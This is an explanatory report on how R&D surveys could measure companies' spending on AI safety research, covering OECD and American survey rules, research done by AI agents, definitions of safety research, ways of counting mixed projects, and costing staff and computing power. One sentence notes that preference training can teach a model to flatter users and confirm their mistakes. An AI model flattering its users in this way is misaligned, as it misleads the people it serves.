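These classifications leave much safety work out of any R&D figure, and the share left out may grow as methods mature. HMRC warns that kinds of software project that used to qualify may no longer do so, because solutions to what were once technical uncertainties are now available or easy to work out. Successful safety research would often have the same effect, for example by turning a test that once took a team months to devise into a program that anyone in the company can run overnight.

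Take an invented developer that spends $60 million in its first year on devising tests and classifiers, and $20 million on running them. Three years later the methods work well. The developer now spends $30 million on new methods and $90 million on applying the existing ones to every model and every customer's requests. Its safety R&D has halved, although its total safety spending has risen from $80 million to $120 million and people are probably better protected. A rival whose methods kept failing might report more R&D simply because it was still looking for one that worked. (All of these figures are invented.)

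Sharing safety methods could also reduce total reported R&D. If two developers secretly invent the same safeguard, both can probably count the cost as R&D, because neither could have known what the other had found. If one publishes the safeguard first, the other can adopt it without doing any R&D. The industry could then report less research while giving people the same protection at a lower cost.

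A statistician could reasonably reply that none of this is a fault in the R&D figure, because research and operations are different quantities. Medical R&D statistics leave out routine patient care, but this doesn't imply that treating patients is unimportant, because health spending has its own statistics. A figure for how much a developer spends on learning new things about safety should likewise leave out routine work. Measuring all of its safety spending requires a second figure, which a survey can ask for.

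There is a precedent for this in innovation surveys, which collect companies' spending on innovation other than R&D. The OECD treats a very small figure there as a possible sign that a company has reported ordinary work as R&D. The same check could work for safety. If a developer reported $100 million of safety research and almost nothing for running tests, classifiers and monitors, the statistical office would have a good reason to call. (This figure is also invented.)

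Asking for both figures would also make borderline cases less important. If two developers disagreed about whether rerunning a dangerous-capability test is research, their R&D figures would not be comparable. But if both included the cost in one figure or the other, the disagreement would not affect the sum of research and operations. This is a considerable advantage because so many classifications depend on the purpose of the work.

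The second question, however, would need its own definition, which the Manual doesn't supply. Safety operations overlap with ordinary computer security, content moderation and customer support. A developer could make its safety spending look much larger by including all of these, so the statistical office would have to specify which activities count.

### Research done by AI agents

The rules so far assume that people do the research. At AI developers, a good part of it is now done by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold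 increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Writing code is only one part of research, but Anthropic also reports that agents carried out a safety project almost from start to finish. In April 2026 it published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The gap to close ran from how well the weak supervisor would do alone to how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

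The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those in Anthropic's products, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can do research than that they have solved the problem.

To count as R&D under the Manual, such a project must involve a researcher, because the OECD holds that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D". The supervision experiment appears to meet this requirement, because people formulated the problem and decided what would count as success. In its software guidance, the OECD suggests that surveys describe researchers as R&D managers and professionals, including people responsible for planning or overseeing a significant part of a project. Someone who directs a group of agents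 fits this description well, and the agents' computing power is then a project cost, much like that of running a laboratory instrument.

A project in which an AI agent had also chosen the problem would be harder to classify. A literal reading of the Manual would exclude it, however new and useful the findings. Strangely, the same discovery could then count as R&D if a person had nominally supervised it, but not if nobody had. The OECD introduced the requirement for human involvement while explaining why routine work is not creative, and it probably wasn't thinking of agents that can run experiments. Companies could also get round a literal reading fairly easily by putting an employee's name on each project.

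People still seem to have an advantage in choosing problems, though it may be shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and had its models suggest a next step. Its best model in November 2025 suggested a better step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This shows progress between models, but not that they generally have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement and used another copy of Claude to judge the answers.

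Even when a person is clearly in charge, automation can cast doubt on whether machine learning work is still R&D because, as the OECD warns, it may make the work effectively routine. One of the OECD's examples, a fictional case from the Australian government's tax guidance, involves a company that wants to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. Experts can't say beforehand which combination of variables will work, so the company trains a model repeatedly on different combinations and tests the results. This experiment can qualify under the Australian rules. But if a standard tool could reliably find the best combination overnight, the company would know how to get its answer and what it would cost, and there would be little uncertainty left.

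The same reasoning would exclude an automated system that retrained a misuse classifier every night by a proven method, but not the supervision experiment, because nobody knew whether any method would close the gap. A statistician should therefore ask what was unknown when the project began, and can't learn much about that from whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

More capable agents could also change which problems count as uncertain. HMRC asks whether a competent professional could readily work out the solution from what is already available, but doesn't specify whether this professional has an AI agent to help. If an engineer with an agent can solve in an afternoon a problem that would have taken a team a month in 2024, it is debatable whether the problem still involves technical uncertainty. If such problems no longer counted, reported R&D would fall while research was speeding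 up.

The amount of research that agents do is also hard to measure. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey on model use that Anthropic had cited in a February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A statistical office would face the same problem if it asked developers what share of their safety research was done by agents. It would probably get better answers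 by asking for amounts that companies can look up, such as the cost of the computing power the agents used.

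## How to separate safety research from other AI research

The five criteria for R&D don't depend on a project's purpose. A team that studies how a language model stores facts may want to make the model safer, cheaper to run or better at selling products, and its work can qualify as R&D in all three cases. A statistical office that wants a figure for safety research therefore has to ask companies about purpose as well, and small differences in the wording of the question can double the resulting figure.

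### Fields, objectives and technologies

One way statisticians already sort R&D is by field of research, meaning the branch of knowledge a project belongs to. The OECD's Frascati Manual lists six broad fields and places computer science within the natural sciences. Field is a poor way to identify safety research, because interpretability research and research on better-targeted advertising are both computer science, while a study of why people trust chatbots too much might be psychology.

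Governments also break down their research budgets by socio-economic objective, such as health, defence, energy or the environment. If a health ministry and a defence ministry funded research on the same chemical reaction, one to develop a drug and the other an explosive, their budgets would record it under different objectives. Classifying research by objective is closer to what we need to measure safety research, but the standard list has no objective for AI safety. Objectives also suit governments better than companies, because a ministry usually has to state a programme's purpose when it requests funding.

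In the US BERD Survey, NCSES asks companies about both the purpose and the technology of their R&D. Companies first give the percentage of their R&D that had applications in each of five areas: energy, environmental protection, defence, health and agriculture. They then give the percentage that was for each of four technologies: software, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. R&D on an AI system that reads X-rays would count under health in the first group and under both software and AI in the second.

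The percentages refer to R&D that companies both paid for and carried out in the United States, which totaled $635 billion in 2023. The results below are from NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, with the shares calculated from its totals.

| Area | What companies include | 2023 total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Health or medical applications, including clinical trials | $145.3 billion | 22.9% |
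| Energy | Production, distribution, storage and efficiency, but not prospecting | $39.4 billion | 6.2% |
| Defence | Military applications and homeland security | $15.2 billion | 2.4% |
| Environmental protection | Environmental applications, including pollution abatement | $10.3 billion | 1.6% |
| Agriculture | New or much better fertilisers, pesticides, equipment and methods | $8.2 billion | 1.3% |
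| Software | Software products and software embedded in other products or projects | $286.3 billion | 45.0% |

The five application areas add up to 34% of the total, so companies assigned at least 65% of their R&D to none of them. Most business research presumably has no public purpose that governments ask about.

NCSES changes its list of questions fairly often. It added questions on defence, health and agriculture in 2012, dropped one on photonics and optics in 2015, and added one on AI in 2018. A new question on AI safety would be an ordinary change to the form. But NCSES asks about application areas only in odd-numbered years, to reduce the work for companies, and a two-year gap would be long for a field in which developers release new models every few months.

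### Environmental protection as a model

The existing question on environmental protection is the closest to a question on AI safety, because neither environmental protection nor AI safety is a product or an industry. A carmaker, a paint manufacturer and a power company can all do environmental research, and each probably spreads it across several departments. Environmental research also tends to have a commercial motive, since an engine that burns less fuel pollutes less and is easier to sell.

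Companies report what percentage of their R&D "had environmental protection applications, including pollution abatement". In guidance separate from the survey question, NCSES adds two rules, which also apply to the other application areas.

Under the first rule, a project counts only if environmental protection was an intended application from its inception. A company can't claim the cost of a finished project just because the result happens to reduce pollution. For AI safety, this rule would help prevent relabelling, because a developer would need a project plan or budget request that mentioned safety before the work began. It would also exclude some valuable research. If engineers built a tool to find out why a model was slow, and the tool later helped to expose deception, its original cost would not count. A developer that knew the rule could also get around it by mentioning safety in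 every plan.

The second rule is that the project's whole cost counts, even if the project has other applications. Suppose a company's only project is a battery for military drones, which it intends from the start to serve both energy and defence. It would report 100% under energy and 100% under defence. NCSES allows the percentages to sum to more than 100%.

Under the rule about whole costs, a company doesn't have to decide how much of a battery is "energy" and how much is "defence", but the rule appears only in the guidance. The form says only that companies may report the same R&D in several areas, and its example for the energy question is a semiconductor company that reports 10% because 10% of its R&D "was focused on" energy efficiency. Someone who filled in the form without reading the guidance could reasonably conclude that only projects mainly about energy count.

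This sort of vagueness may have made the environmental total less reliable. NCSES marks an estimate when more than half of it comes from filling in missing answers and adjusting for companies that did not respond. Among the five application areas for company-funded R&D, only environmental protection has this mark, even though agriculture is smaller. Perhaps this is because companies know when they are working on a tractor or a vaccine, but have no obvious way to look up which projects were meant to protect the environment. An AI developer could have the same trouble with safety, although the largest developers have teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names.

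A safety question modelled on this one would have two further gaps. NCSES asks separately about R&D that others pay a company to do, and the answers can differ greatly. Defence makes up 2.4% of the R&D that companies fund themselves but 35% of the R&D that others fund. If a government paid a developer to study biological risks, the cost would appear only under R&D funded by others. NCSES also doesn't ask about the applications of R&D that American companies carry out abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an American safety question would miss much of Alphabet's safety research unless it covered foreign work.

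### The American questions on software and AI

The technology questions seem more promising at first because they already cover AI by name. NCSES defines AI as a branch of computer science and engineering "devoted to making machines intelligent". It describes intelligence as what allows something to take in and analyse its surroundings, decide how to respond and "act appropriately in its environment". The guidance's three main examples are speech recognition (as in a digital assistant), machine vision (as in systems that inspect objects) and machine learning (as in sales forecasting). It also lists several other technologies, including biometrics, virtual agents and software that analyses or writes text.

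None of these is a safety category. Safety research on AI models still belongs in the total, since a model that helps a stranger make a weapon is not acting appropriately in its environment. But a developer's answer would combine a study of deception in language models with work on a better shopping recommender. The total for all companies, $62 billion in 2023, therefore doesn't show how much of the work concerned safety.

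The question is even less informative about a company that works only on AI. Such a company could correctly answer 100% every year, whether it spent a tenth of its budget on safety or none.

Companies also report R&D for "software products or software embedded in other projects or products", including software they write for a single research project and never use again. As with the application areas, they count a project's whole cost even if the project has other uses. Nearly every project at an AI developer counts as both software and AI, so the developer might report close to 100% of its R&D under each. This causes no problem unless someone adds the two percentages together.

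NCSES considers a company's original intent when it classifies R&D by application but not when it classifies R&D by technology, such as software or AI, presumably because anyone can see from the finished work whether the company used the technology. Finished code alone doesn't show whether a project was meant to prevent harm, so a question about safety research belongs with the application areas, even though its subject is a technology.

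### What counts as AI safety research

A survey question about safety research would also need a definition, and there is no accepted one. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had to write its own when it began tracking published AI safety research. It defines the field as research "focused" on making AI systems carry out their "intended functions" well, and with few harmful side effects, once people use them in the real world.

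ETO explains that "focused" means safety has to be the main subject of an article, so a short impact assessment at the end of a paper on something else isn't enough. The connection to safety must also be direct. An article arguing that one ethical theory is better than another probably doesn't count, but one on how to make an AI system follow that theory probably does.

The "intended functions" are those that the system's creators or deployers had in mind. They often don't state their intentions, so ETO assumes that they did not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, it assumes that a carmaker does not intend its self-driving cars to kill people, even if the carmaker never says so. Side effects must result directly from what a system does, which excludes research on whether AI might eventually destabilise governments.

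The resulting list is broad and includes explaining how models work, aligning them with human values and intentions, making them robust against malicious inputs, reducing unwanted bias, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. It leaves out general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, even though more accurate systems are often safer. It also leaves out research that applies AI to other safety problems, such as crime or computer intrusion. ETO describes its figures as estimates and accepts that informed people could draw the boundary differently.

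In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) count technical and policy research on "safety and reliability" over the whole life of a model, including research that identifies harms, reduces them or makes models more reliable. They contrast this broader scope with an earlier count by Delaney, Guest and Williams, which covers only technical research on models before release.

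| Kind of research | ETO | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning models with human intentions | Included | Included |
| Unwanted bias | Included | Included |
| Public policy on AI safety | Usually excluded | Included |
| Privacy | Mostly excluded | Included |

Much of the disagreement is over which harms matter. Strauss and colleagues are mainly worried about products that people already use. They want more research on persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medicine and finance. They argue that companies concentrate on pre-release testing and alignment partly for commercial reasons. Someone more worried that a future model could escape human control might consider that pre-release work the most important part of the field, and research on misleading advertisements a separate subject.

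The definitions from ETO and from Strauss and colleagues were written to sort papers and would need changes before an accountant could use them. ETO's staff can read an article and decide what it is mainly about, but a company has to classify projects that may not have produced an article and that it may have done for mixed reasons.

### Research that makes models both safer and more useful

Preference training is probably the hardest case. In its usual form, people compare two answers from a model and choose the better one, and developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model to give answers that people would prefer. The same training run can teach the model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, because people mark those instructions down, and to be a better assistant, because they also mark down rambling or unhelpful answers.

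There is a good case for counting preference training as safety research. After initial training, a model only predicts text, and it will continue a dangerous document as readily as a harmless one. Preference training is one of the main ways to make it behave as its developers intend. ETO's list and Strauss and colleagues' categories would both include research on preference training.

The argument against counting preference training as safety research is that developers would do it anyway. Few people would pay for an assistant that ignored their instructions, and Strauss and colleagues observe that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. If a safety figure consists largely of work that any company would do to sell its product, it doesn't show how much the company is willing to spend on safety for its own sake. People also tend to prefer answers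 that agree with them, so preference training can teach a model to flatter its users and confirm their mistakes.

These arguments are partly about what the figure is for. A government that wants to know how much research is being done on controlling models should count preference training whatever the motive, just as it would count research on cleaner engines at a company that only wanted to sell more cars. A government deciding what to fund might be more interested in research that companies have little commercial reason to do, and would then leave out most preference training.

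What a company intended when it approved a project is easier to establish than what it would have done without a commercial reason, because it may have written its intentions down. Asking companies the hypothetical question would be a mistake, since nobody can check the answer and every company has an incentive to give a flattering one. A statistical office could then ask companies to report preference training as a separate amount, which readers could include or leave out.

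### Estimates from published papers

Without a survey, researchers have tried to use developers' publications to estimate what share of their research is about safety. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "risk" and "testing", which about half of the papers contained. They then used an AI model to pick out which of these papers were actually about safety and reliability, and to sort them into eight categories.

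This left 1,178 safety papers, of which 383 had an author at one of the companies. The companies had 2,157 other generative AI papers, so about 15% of their generative AI papers were on safety. At the universities the share was about 12%. The row for "all" generative AI papers in the study's main table evidently leaves out the safety papers, because the total comes to 9,439 only when they are added. Dividing 383 by the 2,157 in that row would wrongly give 18% for the companies.

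Because many papers have authors at several institutions, Strauss and colleagues also gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. A company with two of a paper's four authors received half a paper. By this count, the companies published 255 safety papers out of 1,527, or 17%. The choice of method makes little difference here.

The definition matters much more. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on particular risks and uses, including misinformation, persuasion, medicine, finance, copyright and factual errors. They found 67 company papers, about 4% of the total after adjusting for authorship. Not all of these were safety papers. The classifier put 55% of the papers on hallucinations and other errors in the safety category, but only 26% of those on medicine. Defining AI safety mainly as preventing harm in these areas would therefore give a figure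 below 4%, compared with 17% for the same papers under the broader definition. Excluding alignment would also lower the 17% considerably, because company safety papers are concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation.

Lennart Finke tried a simpler method in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He gave an AI model only the titles and asked how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a publication as safety if the model gave safety a probability of about 50% or more. He estimated that safety's share of publications had fallen steadily at Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, and had risen at OpenAI.

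Finke warned that his measure had only a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. Readers soon found that he had not searched a separate site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. The fall could therefore partly, or even entirely, reflect a change in where Anthropic published its research. Titles also give little information about a project's purpose, and the AI model had no set definition of safety to apply.

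In both studies, safety's share of published research could be far higher than its share of all research. As one reader of Finke's analysis pointed out, developers rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, whereas they have less reason to keep safety research secret. But Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work in other sciences, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its language model research than it is.

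Papers also differ enormously in cost, yet a paper on an afternoon's experiment counts the same as one on a training run that cost millions of dollars. Neither study can show what share of a developer's research budget goes to safety, and both are better evidence of what developers choose to publish.

### Three ways to count a mixed project

A survey could measure spending instead of papers, but the statistical office would still have to decide how to count projects that are only partly about safety. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $4 billion on R&D. Four of its projects have safety as an intended purpose, and its managers have estimated how much of each project is about safety.

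| Project | Cost | Safety share | Whole cost | Majority purpose | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $60m | 100% | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Preference training | $200m | 30% | $200m | $0 | $60m |
| Misuse classifiers | $100m | 80% | $100m | $100m | $80m |
| New jailbreak tests | $40m | 90% | $40m | $40m | $36m |
| Total | $400m | | $400m | $200m | $236m |
| Share of all R&D | | | 10% | 5% | 5.9% |

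(All of these figures are invented. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.)

Under the American rule for application areas, the developer counts the whole cost of all four projects and reports 10%. If it counts only projects that are mostly about safety, it excludes preference training and reports 5%. If it counts each project in proportion to its safety share, it reports 5.9%. The research is the same in each case, and the developer could defend any of the three figures in public.

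Counting whole costs is the easiest rule to apply, because managers only have to decide whether safety was one of a project's purposes. It's also the easiest to exploit. Suppose that the developer spends another $1,000 million of its budget on training a new model, and 1% of this work is meant to make the model safer. Under the whole-cost rule, the safety figure rises from $400 million to $1,400 million, or 35% of R&D. Under the proportional rule it rises by $10 million. (These figures are also invented.)

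The majority rule avoids this problem and resembles the way people classify papers. ETO, for example, asks what an article is mainly about. But the rule makes the total depend heavily on a single judgement. If the managers decided that preference training was 51% safety rather than 30%, the majority figure would double to $400 million, while the proportional figure would rise only to $278 million.

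Both rules also depend on how the company divides its work into projects. If the developer split preference training into a $60 million project on refusing harmful requests and a $140 million project on being helpful, the whole-cost figure would fall to $260 million and the majority figure would rise to $260 million, even though the work had not changed. The proportional figure would stay at $236 million.

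Counting in proportion is therefore the best of the three rules for estimating a total, and it also ensures that safety and non-safety spending add up to 100%. But the shares are guesses. No accounting system records that 30% of a training run was for safety, and two sensible managers might estimate the share at 20% and 50%. For the invented developer, this range would put the total between $216 million and $276 million, which is still much narrower than the gap between the other two rules.

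A statistical office doesn't have to choose one rule. Once a company has listed its projects with their costs and safety shares, calculating the total under each of the three rules takes a few minutes. If the totals are close, the definition of a safety project has little effect on the result. A large gap would show that the company does a lot of mixed work and that readers shouldn't rely on any single figure.

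### A draft survey question

The draft below combines the American rule on intention with all three ways of counting. It is an illustration that a statistical office would need to test before using.

> How much of the R&D that your company paid for and performed this year was for projects with AI safety as an intended purpose from the start? AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing harm, whether through their own behaviour or through misuse. Report domestic and foreign R&D separately.
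>
> a. The whole cost of these projects, including projects with other purposes
>
> b. The part of line a for projects in which safety accounts for more than half of the cost
>
> c. Your best estimate of the part of line a that was for safety alone
>
> d. The part of line c that was for training models on human or AI preferences
>
> Include research to:
>
> - understand how models work, in order to predict or prevent harm
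> - train models to act as their developers and users intend
> - devise new tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour
> - find new ways to detect misuse, or to monitor and stop AI systems
> - reduce unfair bias and direct harm to users
>
> Exclude:
>
> - general improvements in accuracy, speed or cost, even if they also make a system safer
> - the use of AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as crime or road accidents
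> - security for the company's own offices, networks and accounts
> - lobbying, publicity and commentary on public policy
> - routine tests, monitoring and legal compliance, which are not R&D

The hypothetical developer in the table would report $400 million on line a, $200 million on line b, $236 million on line c and $60 million on line d, if all its work was in the United States. A reader who doesn't count preference training as safety research could subtract line d from line c and get $176 million, or 4.4% of R&D.

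Some of the draft's choices are debatable. It includes bias, as ETO does, because an unfair decision is a harm that an AI system causes directly, but this will disappoint readers who care only about catastrophes. It excludes policy research, which Strauss and colleagues include, mainly because a company could too easily pass off lobbying as research. It also excludes ordinary security, following the American question on defence, where companies leave out products such as anti-virus software unless they are for military or national security use. However, some people in the field would count research on stopping thieves from copying a model, since a stolen model may lose its safeguards. An office that agreed could add this research to the inclusions.

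The question includes the rules because companies may not read separate guidance. This makes it long by the standards of the BERD Survey, whose question on environmental protection takes up two lines. The extra length is easier to justify for a few dozen AI developers than for the 46,000 companies in the American sample.

The most useful test would be to write short descriptions of about 20 projects, some chosen because they are hard to classify, and ask staff at several developers to fill in the form as if the projects were their own. Everyone would have the same costs, so any differences in the totals would come from how they understood the question. If their answers on line c still differed widely after a round or two of rewording, the office would have good reason to publish only lines a and b, or to leave the question off the form.

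## How to count money, staff and computing power

A company that knows which of its projects are safety research still has to work out what they cost. The OECD's Frascati Manual has detailed rules for this, meant mainly to count each piece of research only once. The rules work well for salaries and contracts but less well for computing power, one of an AI developer's largest costs, because the recorded cost of the same research can depend on whether the developer rents or owns its chips.

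### Who reports a contract

The OECD calls R&D that a company performs itself "intramural" and R&D that it pays others to perform "extramural". It also distinguishes internal funds, such as sales revenue or money raised from investors, from external funds, which somebody else provides for the research. A company's intramural R&D can therefore include work that a customer or a government paid for.

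A country's R&D total is the sum of intramural R&D spending by all performers in the country. The OECD strongly recommends collecting the figures from performers rather than funders. Performers know whether the money went on research, how much they used and in which year, while a funder may only know what it paid or promised to pay.

If a developer pays an outside lab $5 million for work on safety tests and both count the contract as intramural R&D, the national total will be $5 million too high. The correct way to record the payment depends on what the lab does for the money.

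| What the lab does | Developer's intramural R&D | Lab's intramural R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Devises a new test, as a research project of its own | $0 | $5m |
| Runs routine tests that the developer needs for its own research | $5m | $0 |
| Lends staff who work in the developer's team, under its managers | $5m | $0 |

(These figures are invented.)

When the lab devises a new test, the developer still reports the $5 million, but as extramural R&D, which statisticians don't add to the total. If the lab pays a university $1 million of that to do part of the research, the lab's intramural R&D falls to $4 million and the university reports the other $1 million. The OECD suggests that surveys may need a specific question to identify money that a company has only passed on.

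Companies can easily get this wrong, because accounting standards let them combine the two kinds of R&D in their annual reports, as long as the research is for their benefit. A developer that copied the figure from its accounts would count the lab's work as its own. The OECD notes in its guidance on software that an opposite error may offset this one, because the survey may never reach the contractor. The American survey, for example, covers only for-profit companies with at least 10 employees, according to NCSES. It would leave out a non-profit testing lab or a company of six people, although a separate survey covers very small businesses.

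A badly worded safety question could also miss the contract. The draft question in the previous section covers only R&D that a company both paid for and performed. The developer only paid for the new test and the lab only performed the work, so neither would report the $5 million. A statistical office could fix this by also asking each company about safety research it performs for others.

### Counting staff

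Labour is usually the largest current cost of R&D. The OECD includes wages, bonuses, stock options, pension contributions and payroll taxes, but only for the time people spend on R&D, even if they work in a research department. At AI developers, stock options can be worth more than a salary, so the cost of a researcher may depend heavily on when the company values the options.

There are two ways to count staff. A headcount is the number of people who contributed to R&D, preferably on a fixed date. A full-time equivalent (FTE) figure is the hours people actually spent on R&D, divided by the hours a full-time employee conventionally works in the same period. An engineer who spends 40% of her time on R&D for half the year and then leaves counts as one person in a headcount but 0.2 FTE.

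The OECD prefers FTEs for comparing countries and headcounts for describing the workforce, such as its age or qualifications. The difference between them can be large at a company that is growing quickly. If a safety team grows steadily from 40 people in January to 120 in December, and all of them work only on research, a headcount at the end of the year gives 120 but the FTE figure is about 80. (These figures are invented.)

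Nobody can count as more than one FTE, so a researcher who works 70 hours a week counts the same as a colleague who works 40. The OECD also recommends leaving out people who spend less than a tenth of their year on R&D, or about 20 working days. This is sensible for most companies, but it could exclude a lot of work at a developer that asks its whole engineering staff to help with safety research for a short time. If 500 engineers each spent 10 days a year looking for new kinds of attack on a model, they would do 25 person-years of work, and none of them would appear in the staff figures. (These figures are also invented.)

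Support staff count as R&D staff if they directly serve a research project, as an accountant who manages one research team's budget does. Accountants in a central finance office do not count, but the company can include a share of that office's cost as overhead, along with shares of security, cleaning, insurance and utilities. It has to leave out interest payments and any part of these costs that relates to work other than R&D.

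### Equipment and depreciation

The OECD divides R&D spending into current costs, for things a company uses up within a year, and capital costs, for things it uses for longer, such as buildings, machines and some software. Both are part of intramural R&D. Rent is a current cost even if the rented item would last for decades.

Company accountants normally spread the cost of a machine over its useful life, charging part of it each year as depreciation. The Manual instead requires companies to report the full price of R&D equipment in the year of purchase and no depreciation in that year or later ones. Including both would count the same machine twice. Because companies often include depreciation in their internal R&D accounts, the OECD recommends that surveys ask for it as a separate item or tell companies to leave it out.

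The American survey follows company accounts more closely. It counts depreciation as an R&D cost, and NCSES collects capital spending as a separate variable. To compare an American company's R&D with a figure that follows the Manual, a statistician must subtract depreciation and add capital spending.

For most companies the choice makes little difference. American businesses spent $52.8 billion on capital for R&D in 2021, which the OECD puts at 8.3% of business R&D. In Sweden the share was about 7%. The American total included $19.6 billion for machinery and equipment and $16.2 billion for software. An AI developer that buys its own chips could spend a far higher share of its R&D on capital.

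### A worked example with rented and owned chips

For example, a developer might have 80 safety staff who each cost $1.2 million a year and spend 75% of their time on research. The team might rent computing power from a cloud provider and pay by the chip-hour, which is the use of one AI chip for one hour.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 80 people × 75% × $1.2m | $72m |
| Computing power | 20 million chip-hours × $2 | $40m |
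| Overheads | Research share of offices, security and administration | $8m |
| Total | | $120m |

(All of the figures in this example are invented.)

The developer therefore has 60 FTEs and $120 million of safety research. If it had counted all its safety staff's time, the total would have been $144 million. All the costs in the table are current costs, because renting cloud capacity is much like leasing a machine.

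Suppose the developer instead buys 2,500 chips for $100 million. Each runs 8,000 hours a year, which again gives 20 million chip-hours. Electricity and upkeep cost $8 million a year, and the accountants depreciate the chips evenly over five years, at $20 million a year.

| Method | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | $120m | $120m | $600m |
| Owned chips, Frascati Manual | $188m | $88m | $540m |
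| Owned chips, American survey | $108m | $108m | $540m |

The staff do the same research in every year and every row, but under the Manual's rule reported spending falls by 53% in the second year. A government watching the figures might think the developer had abandoned half of its safety work. The American method avoids this, but its totals depend on how long the accountants expect the chips to last. If they expected four years rather than five, depreciation would be $25 million a year and the total $113 million. American companies would also report the $100 million purchase under capital spending, and anyone who added this to the R&D total would count the chips twice.

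The OECD counts equipment at its purchase price in the year of purchase, rather than estimating the economic cost of owning it, because companies can trace purchases in their records and a price is easier to check than an assumed lifespan. One company's large purchase usually makes little difference to a national total because other companies buy in different years. There are too few AI developers for their purchases to even out well, particularly if they all buy a new generation of chips at the same time.

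A developer that followed the Manual correctly might also appear to have misreported its spending. The OECD advises statisticians to treat extraordinary capital spending within R&D as a possible sign of misreporting if it continues for years, but a company that keeps buying chips for research could be reporting such spending accurately.

### Sharing out the cost of chips

In the example, safety researchers have their own chips, but in practice a developer is likely to use the same chips to train models, run experiments and answer customers' questions. The OECD says a company that knows the R&D share of such equipment when it buys it should count that share. Otherwise the company should split the cost, for example according to the proportion of the equipment's users who are R&D staff, or by whatever measure it already uses for its internal budgets, such as shares of time or floor space.

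Chip-hours are a better basis than staff numbers for dividing the cost of AI chips, because one person can use thousands of chips at once. Suppose a developer buys a $1 billion cluster, and safety researchers make up 10% of its users but use 2% of the chip-hours. Their share of the cost would be $100 million if divided by staff numbers and $20 million if divided by chip-hours. A company that allocates chips among its teams should already have records of chip-hours.

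But the Manual counts the cost in the year of purchase, before anyone has used the chips, so the company can only forecast who will use them. It also advises against changing the figures if the company later sells or transfers the equipment, since this could produce negative R&D spending. A developer could buy chips for safety research, move them to a product six months later, and leave the original figure in place. If it moved chips from the product to safety research, it would apparently have no purchase to report.

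A safety survey would do better to record how many chip-hours the research used each year and multiply them by the same standard price for every developer. This departs from the Manual, which uses the amount each company actually paid, but it treats developers that rent chips and developers that own them in the same way. Under the Manual's method, a developer that negotiated a rate of $1.50 per chip-hour would report a quarter less computing cost than one that paid $2 for the same experiments.

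A training run is harder to divide because it can produce both a product and the material for safety research. The OECD's rule about software with other uses seems to cover a model that a developer sells to customers, even if the safety team spends months studying it. The national accounts already record such software as an investment in its own right.

Under this approach, the safety team counts only the computing power that its own work adds. In an invented example, training the model costs $200 million, and the team then spends $6 million on experiments with it and $4 million on retraining copies by a new method. The team's computing cost is $10 million. This figure is fairly easy to check, but it can understate how much the team depends on the product, because no outside researcher could do the same experiments for $10 million. If safety was also a purpose of the original training run,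 the developer has to estimate safety's share of that run's cost, as it does for any mixed project.

The OECD warns statisticians not to assume that everything a company pays a digital platform for software development is R&D. An AI developer may receive a single cloud bill for running experiments and serving customers, and the part for serving customers isn't R&D.

### Dollars, staff or chip-hours

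The same research can make up very different shares of a company's effort, depending on the unit. Suppose the developer with rented chips devotes 1,000 FTEs, 2 billion chip-hours and $6 billion to all of its R&D (these figures are also invented). Its safety research then accounts for 6% of R&D staff, 1% of computing power and 2% of spending, and its press office would probably publish the staff figure because it is the largest.

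Money is the only one of the three units that can combine salaries, chips and rent in a single total, but that total changes with prices. If the price of a chip-hour halved, the developer's safety spending would fall from $120 million to $100 million without any change in the research, and a pay rise would have the opposite effect.

FTEs avoid this problem and are easy to compare from year to year. But they leave out most of what AI agents do, because an agent adds to computing costs but not to staff. A researcher with 50 chips also counts the same as one with 5,000.

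Computing power shows whether researchers can run large experiments, and a team can't easily inflate the figure by giving people new job titles. But an old chip does much less in an hour than a new one, so the figures need an adjustment for speed. Some good safety research also needs very little computing power, so a low share of the company's total could mean either that the company gives its safety team too little or that the team is working on problems it can study in small models.

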